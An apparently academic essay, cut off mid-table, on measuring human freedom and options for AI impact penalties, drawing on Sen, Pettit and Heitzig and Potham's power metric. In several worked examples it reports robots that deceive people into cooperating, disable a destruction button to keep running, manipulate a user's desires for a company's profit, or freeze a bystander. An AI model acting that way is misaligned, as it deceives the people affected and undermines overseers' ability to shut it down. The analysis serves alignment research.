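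The first four axioms imply that power depends on a sum of the form Σ f(C), where f is the same for every goal. The fifth makes f curve upwards, so that one certain goal counts for more than two goals with a 50% chance each. The sixth requires f to be a power function, C^ζ, because only power functions keep rankings the same when all values of C shrink by the same factor. The seventh introduces a logarithm, so that power in separate parts of life adds up. For example, someone with 4 certain goals at work and 8 at home has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = 5 is the sum of log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3.

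Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, their power is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k whatever they do, it seems natural for their power to be the exact opposite, −log₂ k, and this happens only when ζ is 2. With that value:

| Situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
| Four goals, each at even odds | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 bits |
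| One outcome, whatever the person does | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| Two possible destinations, and a driver who goes to the requested one 70% of the time and otherwise to the other | 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 | −0.03 bits |

The last two rows are a problem for anyone who wants this formula to represent freedom. A passenger with the unreliable driver has some control over where she goes, while one whom the driver always takes to the cinema has none. The formula still gives slightly more power to the passenger with no control, because it gives so much weight to certainty. Empowerment would be 0 bits for her and about 0.12 bits for the other passenger, which seems the right order. Reducing ζ to 1.5 would also produce this order, but it would mean giving up the value that the argument from symmetry supports.

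When every goal is certain, the formula is the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count. Like the count, it doesn't depend on what the options are, which Sen rejects. Near-duplicates also inflate both measures. If the designer treats "by red bus" and "by blue bus" as different goals, painting one of two red buses blue increases people's measured power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that including more variations of some goals than of others distorts the result. As one remedy, they suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, but whoever designs the states must then decide how much detail to include.

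### Adding up power over people and time

The power of a population is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over its members, where I is each member's number of bits and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, P is −log₂(1/2 + 1/8), or about 0.68.

The formula protects a person's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so P = 0. If one falls to 0 bits, P falls below 0 however much the other gains. With more people, this protection can fail. At ξ = 1, the robot could justify taking one person's last choice if that raised two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. A larger ξ protects the person even when more people would gain, and ξ = 3 is enough when seven others would.

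Power over time has a similar form. In the simplest case it is

L = −log₂ E[ Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP(sₜ)) ], summed over all future steps t

where γᵣ is the robot's discount factor and η makes it prefer steady power to power that rises and falls. The robot doesn't simply maximise L. It picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after that action. With β = 1, an action that looks one bit better is twice as likely, and with β = 5 it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham recommend keeping β finite because their formula almost certainly misses something important about power, and a robot that maximised it fully might drive that missing aspect to an extreme.

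### What such a robot would do

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the formula in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. The other results come from calculations on simplified situations.

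If people sometimes choose wrongly, and more often when there are more options, then adding options eventually reduces their power. Suppose someone picks the option they want from k with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where b measures how carefully they choose. The robot will then offer about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19, which gives the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 for 5 options and 1.5 for 100. This is an improvement on empowerment, which always favours more options. However, this person gets what they want only 53% of the time with 19 options, compared with 83% with 5, and many people would choose to have 5.

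The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives a wrong order or a wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay discounts their goals by 1%. Obeying at once gives each goal an attainment of 0.891. Asking once raises this to 0.964 because it exposes most mistakes, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the added delay, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 version it asks twice, only because delay is discounted slightly differently. A designer can therefore expect such a robot to ask for confirmation, but how many times it asks depends on details that seem minor.

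Because of the aversion to inequality, the robot generally splits resources equally between two people unless power rises very steeply with resources. If power is the square of a person's share, for example, the robot gives everything to one person.

One of the less welcome results comes from a calculation in which the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill is an extra option, but taking it destroys all the others. With typical settings, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any given step is below about one in a million. Few people would object in this case, but the same reasoning would lead the robot to withhold any option that it expects people to use in a way that reduces their later options. This might include the option to fast, which the man in Sen's example chooses.

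The robot may also have a reason to deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When each knows what the other will do, one cooperates and the other does not. If the robot persuades each of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, because 1/3 is better than 1/6. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises their combined power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about what others will do. They also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase aggregate power. But in this example the robot steers both people to a good result that neither chose knowing the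 facts.

The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people have more power with its help and destruction would end that help permanently. It is more willing to allow a pause button because a pause is temporary. In one calculation, where the person's power is 100 with the robot and 90 without, the robot leaves the pause button working as long as it expects people to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. AUP penalises gains to discourage this kind of resistance. A measure based on people's options doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is useful to people can count its own survival as adding to their options.

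### Penalising losses or rewarding gains

The proposals differ most clearly when an agent can make people's options better. Suppose there is a sixth place, a market, that Mira can't reach. A robot could connect it to her ramp, giving her six places, or block the ramp, leaving her with one. If all six places count equally and every reachable place is certain, the scores change as follows:

| Measure | Connects the market | Blocks the ramp |
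|---|---|---|
| *Be Considerate*, average value | +1/6 | −4/6 |
| *Be Considerate*, falls below the start only | 0 | −4/6 |
| *Be Considerate*, worst case | +1 | 0 |
| Discrete choice | +1 | −4 |
| Non-obstruction | Satisfied | Violated |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | +0.26 bits | −2.32 bits |

The worst-case version misses the blocked ramp because Mira already couldn't reach the market. That made the lowest value on the list zero, so nothing else the robot takes from her can reduce it.

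Rewarding a robot for expanding people's options is closer to Sen's purpose than penalizing it for reducing them, because only the reward gives it a reason to help someone who has never been able to leave home. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen's *Development as Freedom* in support of a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. But Sen also wants the people concerned to decide which functionings matter, and a robot that uses a score to choose which options to expand makes that decision for them.

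Penalising losses is safer than rewarding gains when the robot's model of people is wrong. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Mira can climb stairs, and it could replace her ramp with a staircase that leads to three more places. According to its model, she would have eight places instead of five, a gain of 0.68 bits. In fact she would be unable to leave home, a loss of 2.32 bits. A robot rewarded for increasing her power would replace the ramp. Choosing actions softly does little to prevent this. If only her immediate power counted, with β = 5 the robot would be about ten times as likely to build the staircase as to leave the ramp alone.

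A robot that is only penalised for losses has the same false belief but no reason to act on it. If its task required the staircase, the penalty would not stop it, and Mira would be no better protected than with no penalty, though usually no worse off. The penalty can make a person worse off if the robot's model wrongly counts that person's own choice as a loss, as with the diner and the sushi, because the robot then has a reason to interfere.

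Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot does what its user asks but may not take an action if it expects long-term aggregate power to be lower than if today's level continued forever. This would stop the robot from expanding people's power for its own sake. They note that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, for example if a storm is about to wreck the ramp and nobody can prevent it. The constraint also applies only to the aggregate, so Mira could still lose options if enough other people gained. Non-obstruction doesn't allow this if her goals are listed separately, and neither does the version of *Be Considerate* that counts only drops below the starting level.

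A designer who doubts the robot's model of people could therefore penalise it automatically for each person's loss of options, and have it expand people's options only when they ask. Mira would then have to ask for the path to the market, but she would never ask for a staircase.

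## What an option set leaves out of a person's freedom

Mira would never ask for a staircase because she knows which ways out of the building she can use. Suppose the robot now knows this too, has a complete and correct list of the places she can reach, and loses reward for each one it puts out of her reach. She could still become less free without the robot losing any reward, because a list of what someone could attain leaves out whether she knows how to attain it, who chooses, who could take the options away, and how she came to want what she wants.

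### Options that are open only on paper

An agent told to improve security installs a gate at the top of Mira's ramp. The gate opens from a phone app with six screens, each with three buttons. One wrong press locks the gate until the next day. Relative reachability and AUP assume the best possible course of action, which opens the gate every time. Even if a designer applied them to Mira's options, the penalty would be zero, apart from any discount for the delay. But Mira gets each screen right only 80% of the time, so she gets out on about 26% (0.8⁶) of the days she tries.

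Nobody has forbidden her to leave, so a critic could say that she has lost convenience, not freedom. In his 1987 lecture, Sen discusses a similar dispute about money. The economist Frank Knight thought that people who can't afford something lack power, and that it misuses words to say they are deprived of freedom. Yet Knight also held that freedom to do something is meaningless without the means to do it. Sen cares little which word we use as long as we give weight to what people can actually do. He points out that many major modern famines occurred when food was fairly plentiful. Landless labourers, herders and fishermen starved because they had lost the means of obtaining food, although nobody had violated their formal rights. Knowing which button to press is a means of getting out, just as money is a means of getting food, so it would be odd to count only one of them.

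Mira can at least learn the sequence. Someone who knows exactly what to do but can't bring themselves to do it is a harder case to judge, because we might attribute that to the person rather than to their options. Cote takes weakness of will as a reason to treat access as a matter of degree. On his account, a person's freedom depends on how capable they are of realising each possibility as well as on how many possibilities there are.

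Using a model of how people actually behave, as Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does, fixes much of this. Before the robot fits the gate, Mira has five goals she is certain to attain, which gives her log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of power. Afterwards she is certain to attain only one, staying at home, and the other four each have an attainment of 0.26. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, her power falls to log₂(1 + 4 × 0.26²), or about 0.35 bits. This loss is nearly as large as if the robot had blocked the ramp.

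But under the same model, an agent incurs little penalty for removing options that people are bad at using. Suppose Mira could also reach the market by a badly signed route that she would find one time in ten. If an agent closes that route, her measured power falls by only 0.003 bits. If we assume she would always find the way, it falls by 0.26 bits. The second figure seems fairer, because a few signs might be all she needs. A designer could calculate both losses and penalise the larger, which would protect Mira from the gate and keep the route open until someone puts up signs.

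The behaviour model also has to predict what Mira would do to pursue goals she has never had. Nobody has observed her looking for the market, so the designer will probably use data about other people, most of whom, unlike her, can climb stairs.

### Getting what one would have chosen

Instead of putting up signs, an AI system could fetch what Mira wants from the market. Sen doesn't object to others doing the work. In one of his examples, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eradicating malaria enhances the capability of people in the area, although it doesn't give them more options, since they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area. The 1987 lecture gives historical evidence that public provision can enhance people's capability. Men's life expectancy in England and Wales rose by 6.6 years between 1911 and 1921 and by 6.5 years between 1941 and 1951, compared with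 between 1.2 and 4.1 years in the other decades from 1901 to 1960. Sen credits the wartime distribution of food and health care, and he counts the result as a gain in people's freedom to live long, although few of them had any personal say in the rationing.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1993 that Sen used "capability" for two different things, an objection Philip Pettit sets out in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). Cohen used the word "midfare" for the states that lie between goods and utility, such as being nourished. Sen's argument against measuring goods or utility supports measuring midfare, but he concludes that we should measure capability in the narrower sense of a freedom to achieve such states. A baby, for example, is well nourished because its parents feed it, without exercising any freedom. Cohen also thought that Sen had an "athletic" picture of life that "overestimates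 the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism. He wrote that other people's choices and public policy can greatly enhance what a person can achieve. In earlier work on liberty, he had given the example of an unconscious patient. Her doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would refuse it, although they think she is less likely to recover without it. She exercises no control at the time, but Sen holds that the doctors have served her liberty.

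This answers the charge of athleticism but not the charge of ambiguity. If freedom can include benefits that others deliver, we need a way to distinguish it from good luck. According to Pettit, Cohen complained in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994) that Sen often finds indirect freedom where people's preferences merely happen to be satisfied. Pettit's own test is whether people get a result because they prefer it. He thinks one of Sen's examples, police who prevent muggings, passes as long as the police act because citizens want them to and would be forced to change if they stopped. A malaria campaign that is accountable to the residents passes too. If a mining company drained the swamps for its own convenience, the residents would be just as healthy, but only by luck.

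Begon (2016), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, gives another defense of Sen, arguing that we can use capabilities to decide what a just society should distribute without claiming that they make up all of well-being. That leaves room for Cohen's passive benefits elsewhere in the theory. Similarly, an AI impact measure can penalize lost options without assuming that options are all that matters for well-being.

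Pettit's test can be applied to an AI system that delivers every result a person would have picked. Suppose two household assistants each plan Ana's evenings for a year, and every evening turns out as she would have chosen. The first assistant works from her wishes. The second follows a fixed programme that its maker sold to local businesses, which she can't change but which happens to suit her. If there are four kinds of evening she might have wanted, she can achieve any of the four with certainty using the first assistant, which gives her 2 bits of power. With the second she can achieve only one, which gives her 0 bits. A measure that covers many possible goals therefore captures this aspect of control, which a record of outcomes would miss.

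Pettit's requirement of content-independence is that a free person gets A if they prefer A and B if they prefer B. Without this requirement, a prisoner could become free just by coming to want to stay in prison.

The measure still doesn't show whether Ana does any choosing. With the first assistant, she has 2 bits whether she plans her evenings herself or leaves all the planning to the software. This omission is often harmless, since nobody misses choosing how much chlorine goes into the tap water. But some results can't be delivered on someone's behalf. A birthday present from Ana means something because she picked it, and an apology her assistant wrote and sent isn't quite an apology from her, even if she would have written the same words.

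A designer could handle such cases by using Sen's refined functionings to make "Ana chooses the present" a different outcome from "Ana's friend receives the present". This would require a list of what people want to decide for themselves, which would differ from person to person. The measure would also show a loss only if the assistant stopped Ana from choosing, because the option counts as intact as long as she can take over again. After ten years of relying on the assistant, though, she may have forgotten how to plan a journey. As long as the assistant keeps working, she can still get wherever she wants to go, and no measure of what she can attain with its help will show that she couldn't manage without it.

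### Options that last as long as someone allows

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot removes Mira's ramp and gives her a robot that carries her down the steps whenever she asks. She can still reach all five places, so the penalty is zero. But the operator can end the service at any time without giving a reason.

Pettit argues that options of this kind are not enough for freedom. He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, treatment in the best foreign hospitals and even subsidised helicopters. The potentate doesn't mind if people decline what he offers. His subjects are much better off than before, and he may be very likely to continue, yet Pettit denies that they have capability in the full sense, because everything depends on his favour. The argument resembles the one about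 the prisoner:

1. Suppose that having one's preferences take effect is enough for freedom, even if this depends on a powerful person's goodwill.
2. Someone who has lost that goodwill could then become free by learning to flatter the powerful person, or by learning not to mind flattering him.
3. Nobody becomes free by learning to grovel.
4. So freedom requires that preferences take effect whether or not the powerful person is well disposed.

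A bus ticket gives a passenger a claim on the bus company, while flattering the potentate only improves the flatterer's chances. This difference counts against a defender of the potentate, who could reject the third step by saying that people can get some real freedom by grovelling, just as they can get a bus ticket with money. Cohen seems to have been less troubled by dependence on another person's favour. He held that whatever a person actually has counts as something they have access to, however they came to have it.

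Pettit thinks it isn't enough for a powerful party to guarantee people good results if they have no right to refuse them, because anyone who can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in. That seems right for a ruler, or for a company that can update its software overnight. It's less convincing for a system that nobody can easily change, such as a water supply that runs downhill from a reservoir.

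Pettit offered all this as a defence of Sen. According to Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Sen took it as a serious objection, and replied with three versions of a case much like Mira's:

| A disabled person who ... | Has the capability to go out? | Has freedom in Pettit's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| has no help | No | No |
| always gets help from willing volunteers | Yes | No |
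| has well-paid servants who must obey | Yes | Yes |

Sen argues that someone whom volunteers always help really can go out, and that a theory which classes her with someone stuck indoors leaves out something important. He thinks Pettit's conception of freedom is too narrow because it has a "single focus", whereas freedom has several aspects. Each view makes a distinction that the other lacks, which is a good reason to keep both.

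Qizilbash thinks the two are closer than this exchange suggests. If a person's self-respect requires not relying on volunteers, she can achieve the functioning of self-respect with the servants but not with the volunteers, so her capability sets differ after all. He also notes that Sen quotes Marx's hope that individuals will come to dominate chance and circumstances, instead of being dominated by them, to explain why capability matters. Having a generous potentate is a matter of chance. But the suggestion about self-respect works only for people who mind being dependent, and a subject of the potentate who doesn't mind can lose everything just as suddenly.

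In his 1987 lecture, Sen makes a smaller concession to concerns like Pettit's. He accepts that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom is especially obnoxious, and may call for special attention even where people's overall freedom is much the same. But this applies only after a violation, and the potentate hasn't violated anyone's freedom.

Multiplying each option by the probability that it will last would not distinguish Mira's dependence on the operator from an ordinary physical risk. If the operator has a 1% chance of ending her service this month, each place outside her home counts as 0.99, but a ramp with a 1% chance of collapsing this month would get the same score. A ruler who was certain to stay generous would not lower his subjects' scores at all. Cote instead proposes to measure how robustly options are available, and describes his measure as the first to do so. It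 requires a notion of distance between possible worlds, meaning how much about the world would have to change before an option that is open now became unavailable. Very little would have to change for Mira to lose the carrying service, since one person would only have to change their mind.

A cruder version that an engineer could calculate would count the places Mira could still reach if the robot behaved differently:

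| Arrangement | Today | If the robot stops helping | If the robot tries to obstruct her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp stays, and neighbours can push the robot aside | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The ramp stays, and nobody can move the robot | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The ramp is gone, and the robot carries her | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing further, would produce the third column if applied to Mira's options. Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't, because it measures what people can attain given the robot's own policy. A robot that intends to carry Mira for the rest of her life therefore gives her the same 2.32 bits as a ramp would. A robot that maximised this score would have no reason to prefer the ramp, and if it could carry her slightly faster than she could wheel herself, it would have a reason to replace the ramp.

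The last column is harder to use, because a strong enough robot could always stand in Mira's way, and then every arrangement would score 1. Cote describes the problem as one of people who could interfere easily and with impunity, which suggests that the designer should count only obstruction that nobody would prevent or punish. Mira's score then falls when the robot becomes too heavy for the neighbours to move, or when the operator persuades the city to drop its rules on blocked exits, even if the robot never goes near the ramp. AUP penalises gains in an agent's abilities so that designers can still correct it, and this calculation gives a reason to limit those gains for Mira's sake as well.

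Pettit accepts that dependence comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. Ten volunteers who act separately threaten Mira's freedom less than one does, since all ten would have to refuse before she was left without help. Ten robots from a single operator are no better than one, because a single decision can withdraw them all. A designer should therefore count the people who can decide to withdraw help rather than the number of helpers.

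Much of this problem has to be fixed by means other than the penalty. Pettit describes three ways people can control a government without actively directing it. The government may fear their reaction. Campaigners who share or have taken up their cause may act for them. Or the rules may ensure that those who govern lose whenever the governed lose. Similar pressures could make the carrying service more secure, for example if the operator had to give a year's notice, or if its own directors used the same robots to get to work.

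### Aims that someone else has shaped

Now suppose the operator has put the ramp back and signed a contract never to alter or remove it. The company earns more when Mira stays in and orders deliveries, so it gives her a talking assistant. The assistant never lies, but it mentions the rain, passes on the café's worst reviews and offers her something pleasant whenever she seems restless. After a year she no longer wants to go anywhere.

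None of the measures shows any loss. Mira can still reach five places, so relative reachability is unchanged. Kreps's measure uses a fixed list of possible tastes, so it doesn't depend on which taste she actually has. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals because these change and are hard to identify. Their score therefore stays the same when an AI system replaces one of a person's goals with another.

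Keeping the list of tastes up to date would make things worse. In the earlier example of Ana's commute, her best option is the bicycle, worth 6, when she wants exercise, and the train, worth 5, when she wants to read. If the two moods are equally likely, her options are worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. Closing the railway would leave the bus, worth 3, as the best choice for reading, which would reduce the value of her options by 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now suppose an agent talks her out of reading until she wants to do it only 2% of the time. Her options are then worth 5.98, so a measure that rewards gains would reward the persuasion. Closing the railway would now reduce that value by only 0.04, so an agent that meant to close it would have an incentive to change her tastes first.

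Even if Mira is happy and could go out whenever she liked, one can argue that she has lost some control over where she spends the day. That depends on what she wants, and what she wants now depends on what the company decided a year ago. So where she spends the day depends on the company's decision, much as it would if the company had removed the ramp. Pettit's test of whether someone gets a result because she prefers it doesn't detect this influence, since Mira does stay at home because she prefers to. But Pettit doesn't think such influence is harmless. By his account, even the tradition of Hobbes and Bentham, which takes freedom to be the absence of interference, counts manipulation of the will as interference.

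Qizilbash discusses Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whom Pettit uses to illustrate dependence. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do almost anything she likes, apart from eating macaroons, but he could restrict her at any moment. At the end of the play, Nora also complains that Torvald arranged everything to suit his own tastes, so she came to share them, or pretended to. She leaves to educate herself. Removing Torvald's power to restrict her would have ended the dependence, but she would still have had his tastes.

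But everyone's aims come partly from other people. A friend who drags Mira to a concert may change what she wants for years afterward, and most people would consider that good for her. If every influence on her aims counted as a loss, the assistant could hardly speak to her without causing one.

Some of the assistant's influence is on what Mira notices, and this part is easier to measure. If the assistant leaves the pharmacy off her map, a realistic model of her behaviour that includes what she knows will show that she'd be unlikely to get there if she wanted to. Her attainment for that goal falls, and so does her power. Changing what she wants doesn't lower either, because the calculation is based on what she would do if she wanted to go to the pharmacy, however unlikely she is to want that.

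A designer might treat forming one's own aims as a capability and measure that, which would fit Sen's approach. The New York Review of Books' *Amartya Sen*, a review of *Inequality Reexamined*, attributes to him the view that people are already constrained if poverty, custom or tyranny has left them unable even to think about what they might value. Cote offers a more formal starting point. He argues that freedom is valuable partly because it lets us learn about our own preferences and improve them. He calls this freedom's diagnostic value and constructs ways of measuring it. An evening at the café might teach Mira that she likes company more than she thought. The assistant has made her unlikely to go, but she still can, so she still has the opportunity to learn this.

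A designer could also adapt empowerment, which measures how much Mira's actions affect what happens next, to measure how much the agent's choice of what to say affects what she later wants. If the agent has four campaigns available, and each would reliably make her want a different one of four places, it has 2 bits of influence over her aims. If each campaign only raised the chance that she wants its place from 25% to 40%, with the remaining 60% split equally among the other three, the agent would have about 0.08 bits of influence. This measure would flag a system that could steer people at will, whether or not it had done so yet. It would also flag a good teacher, and it wouldn't distinguish a campaign of hints from a frank argument that Mira is free to answer.

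Two women who both love being at home present a problem similar to that of Sen's two hungry people. One gradually discovered that she loves it, and the other came to love it because an assistant worked on her for a year. They have the same options, behave the same way and want the same things, so a measure of their present situation will give both the same score. Telling them apart requires knowing how each came to want what she wants. A designer can keep a record of what the assistant said and why, and let people outside the company inspect it. A designer can also restrict the assistant's methods without putting a number on Mira's independence. For example, the assistant could tell her about the rain when she asks for the forecast, but could not bring it up in response to her putting on her coat.

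## When a loss of options is permissible

Limiting what the assistant may say to Mira takes options away from the company that runs it, and few people would call that wrong. A uniform penalty, which is the same for every option that anyone loses, treats the company's loss like the loss of Mira's ramp. People also lose options because someone else took them first, because they asked to lose them, or because they received something better in exchange.

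### One seat, two passengers

Suppose Ana and Omar are boarding a bus with one seat left. Considered separately, each can sit or stand, which would give four combinations, but only three are possible because they can't both sit. If either sits, the other loses one of their two options. A robot conductor penalized for each lost option would therefore do best if both stood and left the seat empty.

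The conductor could instead count only the options each passenger can secure regardless of what the other does. Neither can secure the seat, so each has one option on this stricter count. If the conductor then reserves the seat for Ana, Omar loses an option and Ana gains none on the original count, but on the stricter count Ana gains one and Omar loses none.

One person's options can depend on what others choose, a problem Kaushik Basu raised for capability sets in 1987. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) restates it for a market with two traders. Because the supply is fixed, one trader's choice leaves the other only what remains, although textbooks treat each as free to choose any bundle they can afford at the going prices. The paper also compares a party and a train, each with a hundred people and ten seats, one of which stays empty. At the party the seat is empty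 because most guests prefer to stand, while on the train everyone is too polite to take it. A record of who sat and who stood would look the same in both cases, but each guest is free to sit, and it would be wrong to say the same of each passenger.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power can distinguish the two cases, because a guest who wanted to sit would sit, while a polite passenger who wanted to sit would remain standing. The measure also averages over the goals other people might have. If Omar wants the seat half the time, and a coin toss decides when both want it, Ana gets it 75% of the times she wants it. With the settings Heitzig and Potham recommend and no discount for delay, she and Omar each have 0.64 bits of power. Reserving the seat for Ana would give her 1 bit and him none.

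People's options can also depend on one another through prices. Basu and López-Calva present a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which a bicycle lets people earn more by working in the next village. Suppose people's earnings without a bicycle are spread evenly between 40 and 100, a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half, and each one costs 10 to make. Competing sellers would charge 10, and everyone would buy. A monopolist would maximize profit by charging 30, which shuts out everyone who earns less than 60. If the top of the range then rises to 120, the most profitable price rises to 35 and the cut-off to 70. Someone who earns 65 can no longer get to the next village, although nothing about that person has changed. An AI system that helped only the highest earners could have this effect without touching anyone else's property.

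Giving some people new options can weaken the options others already have. Parikh describes a department chairman who would lose a vote by three to two. He brings three friends, passes them off as members and wins by five to three. The friends can now vote, but each real member's vote counts for less.

A designer might respond by protecting only the options that everyone can use at the same time. In *The Construction of Rights*, Dowding and van Hees (2003) conclude that the same requirement for rights would leave people with none or almost none, and they develop an account of rights without it. *Analyzing Capabilities*, a 2020 handbook chapter, uses game theory to distinguish types of capability. A game lists what each person can try, and Basu and López-Calva note that this list doesn't depend on what others choose. Ana and Omar can both reach for the seat, but they care about sitting down,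 and a list of attempts doesn't settle which of them should sit.

### An assistant with one user

An AI assistant that works for one person will often settle such conflicts in that person's favour. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects a bystander. Their five-by-five gridworlds contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move them.

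The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither received any reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander. The measure was the bystander's own empowerment over the next three steps, calculated from how the bystander acts rather than from the best way of acting. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if this quantity, added up over an episode with later steps discounted, is lower than with an assistant that moves at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which that happened, with 100 random layouts for each row:

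| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Because this definition counts even a tiny fall, an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would score about 50%. Most of these figures therefore don't show that helping one person usually harms another. The 96% does show harm, because in that case the assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. On the same layouts, the empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to prevent those movements,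 so a designer's choice of objective can matter more than the layout of the room.

In one of the layouts with the largest losses, the assistant, which could only push boxes, parked on the bystander's goal square and stayed there, much as the delivery robot parked on Mira's ramp. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment because the loss is measured against an assistant moving at random, which would sometimes have shifted the box by accident. Measured against an assistant that did nothing, the loss would have been zero.

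As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts, and in 106 of them the user's own assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, but the researchers acknowledge that nothing in the setting determines whom the assistant should put first. A user who pays for an assistant can reasonably expect it to give them some priority, as long as there are some things it may not do to anyone.

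### A minimum, and a life worth choosing

London and Heidari try to identify those things. They hold that everyone is entitled to a set of basic capabilities, and to pursue any reasonable plan of life that doesn't encroach on other people's basic entitlements. Their model begins with Sen's set Q of achievable functioning vectors, with social conditions added as an explicit influence on what a person can achieve. It then evaluates each vector b in two ways:

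- r(b) lists how well the person would do on each basic capability, for which London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list. A vector θ gives the minimum acceptable level of each.
- v(b) lists how well b serves each of the person's own goals in life. It reflects considered values, as opposed to a passing desire. The goals stay separate because some people's values can't be put on a single scale.

From these come two smaller sets. "Real freedom", written Q\*, contains the achievable lives that meet every minimum:

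Q\* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

The set of best lives, M, contains the achievable lives that no other achievable life improves on. A life is left out of M only if another achievable life is at least as good for all the person's goals and better for at least one.

London and Heidari use these sets to state two conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for an interaction to be permissible. The minimum condition is that the interaction must not empty Q\*. The life-plan condition is that, for every life in M, the person must still have a life open to them that serves each of their goals at least as well.

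Suppose Mira can live in four ways and cares about her pottery and her family. The minimum for health and for company is 2, and all the scores are invented:

| Life | Health, company | Pottery, family | If she loses only this life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the studio | 3, 2 | 5, 2 | Breaks the life-plan condition |
| Afternoons with her sister | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | Breaks the life-plan condition |
| Days in front of the television | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Breaks neither condition |
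| Days and nights in the studio | 1, 1 | 6, 1 | Breaks the life-plan condition |

A uniform penalty is 1/4 in every row. London and Heidari's conditions treat the television differently, since Mira can lose it without losing anything she values. They also protect the life of days and nights in the studio, although it falls below both minimums. London and Heidari accept that someone may find fulfilment in working longer hours than is good for them, and that respect for them counts against forcing them to stop. They think a society can still reasonably prohibit some very dangerous choices, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if it can justify overriding people for their own good.

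In the model, it is also sufficient for a meaningful benefit that an agent improves either Q\* as measured by r or M as measured by v. A set is improved if each item in it is kept or replaced with something at least as good, and at least one is replaced with something better. A kiln that raised Mira's studio days from (5, 2) to (6, 2) would qualify. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music gives most of them only what London and Heidari call a weak benefit, because it adds to Q without advancing anything that matters much to them.

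### Why Q\* may shrink

The minimum condition requires only that Q\* contain at least one life. London and Heidari give two reasons for not protecting the size of Q\*. First, Q\* represents a social minimum, not how well someone's life is going, so shrinking it may be acceptable if the person stays above every minimum and gets something in return. Second, losses that damage a person's own plans will violate the life-plan condition anyway.

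Most of the protection therefore comes from the life-plan condition, which protects less than Sen would. In his example of four styles of life, losing B, C and D breaks neither condition if A serves all of the person's goals at least as well. The life-plan condition is in effect the best-option rule extended to several goals, and it has the same gaps. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. Mira might miss the television if her sister moved abroad and Mira's hands became too stiff for pottery.

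The minimum condition also has nothing to protect when Q\* is already empty. If a storm has wrecked Mira's ramp and she can't live adequately indoors, London and Heidari say that an agent must at least not further reduce her access to basic capabilities. They regard her situation as a moral shortcoming that ought to be corrected, and an agent that repaired the ramp would be assisting her. But the two conditions don't require any particular agent to repair it.

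### Telling assistance from its opposites

London and Heidari use the model to explain why some ways of influencing people are wrong. In each of the following cases, someone's behaviour changes, and what matters is whose aims the change serves:

| Relation | Whose aims decide | Case |
|---|---|---|
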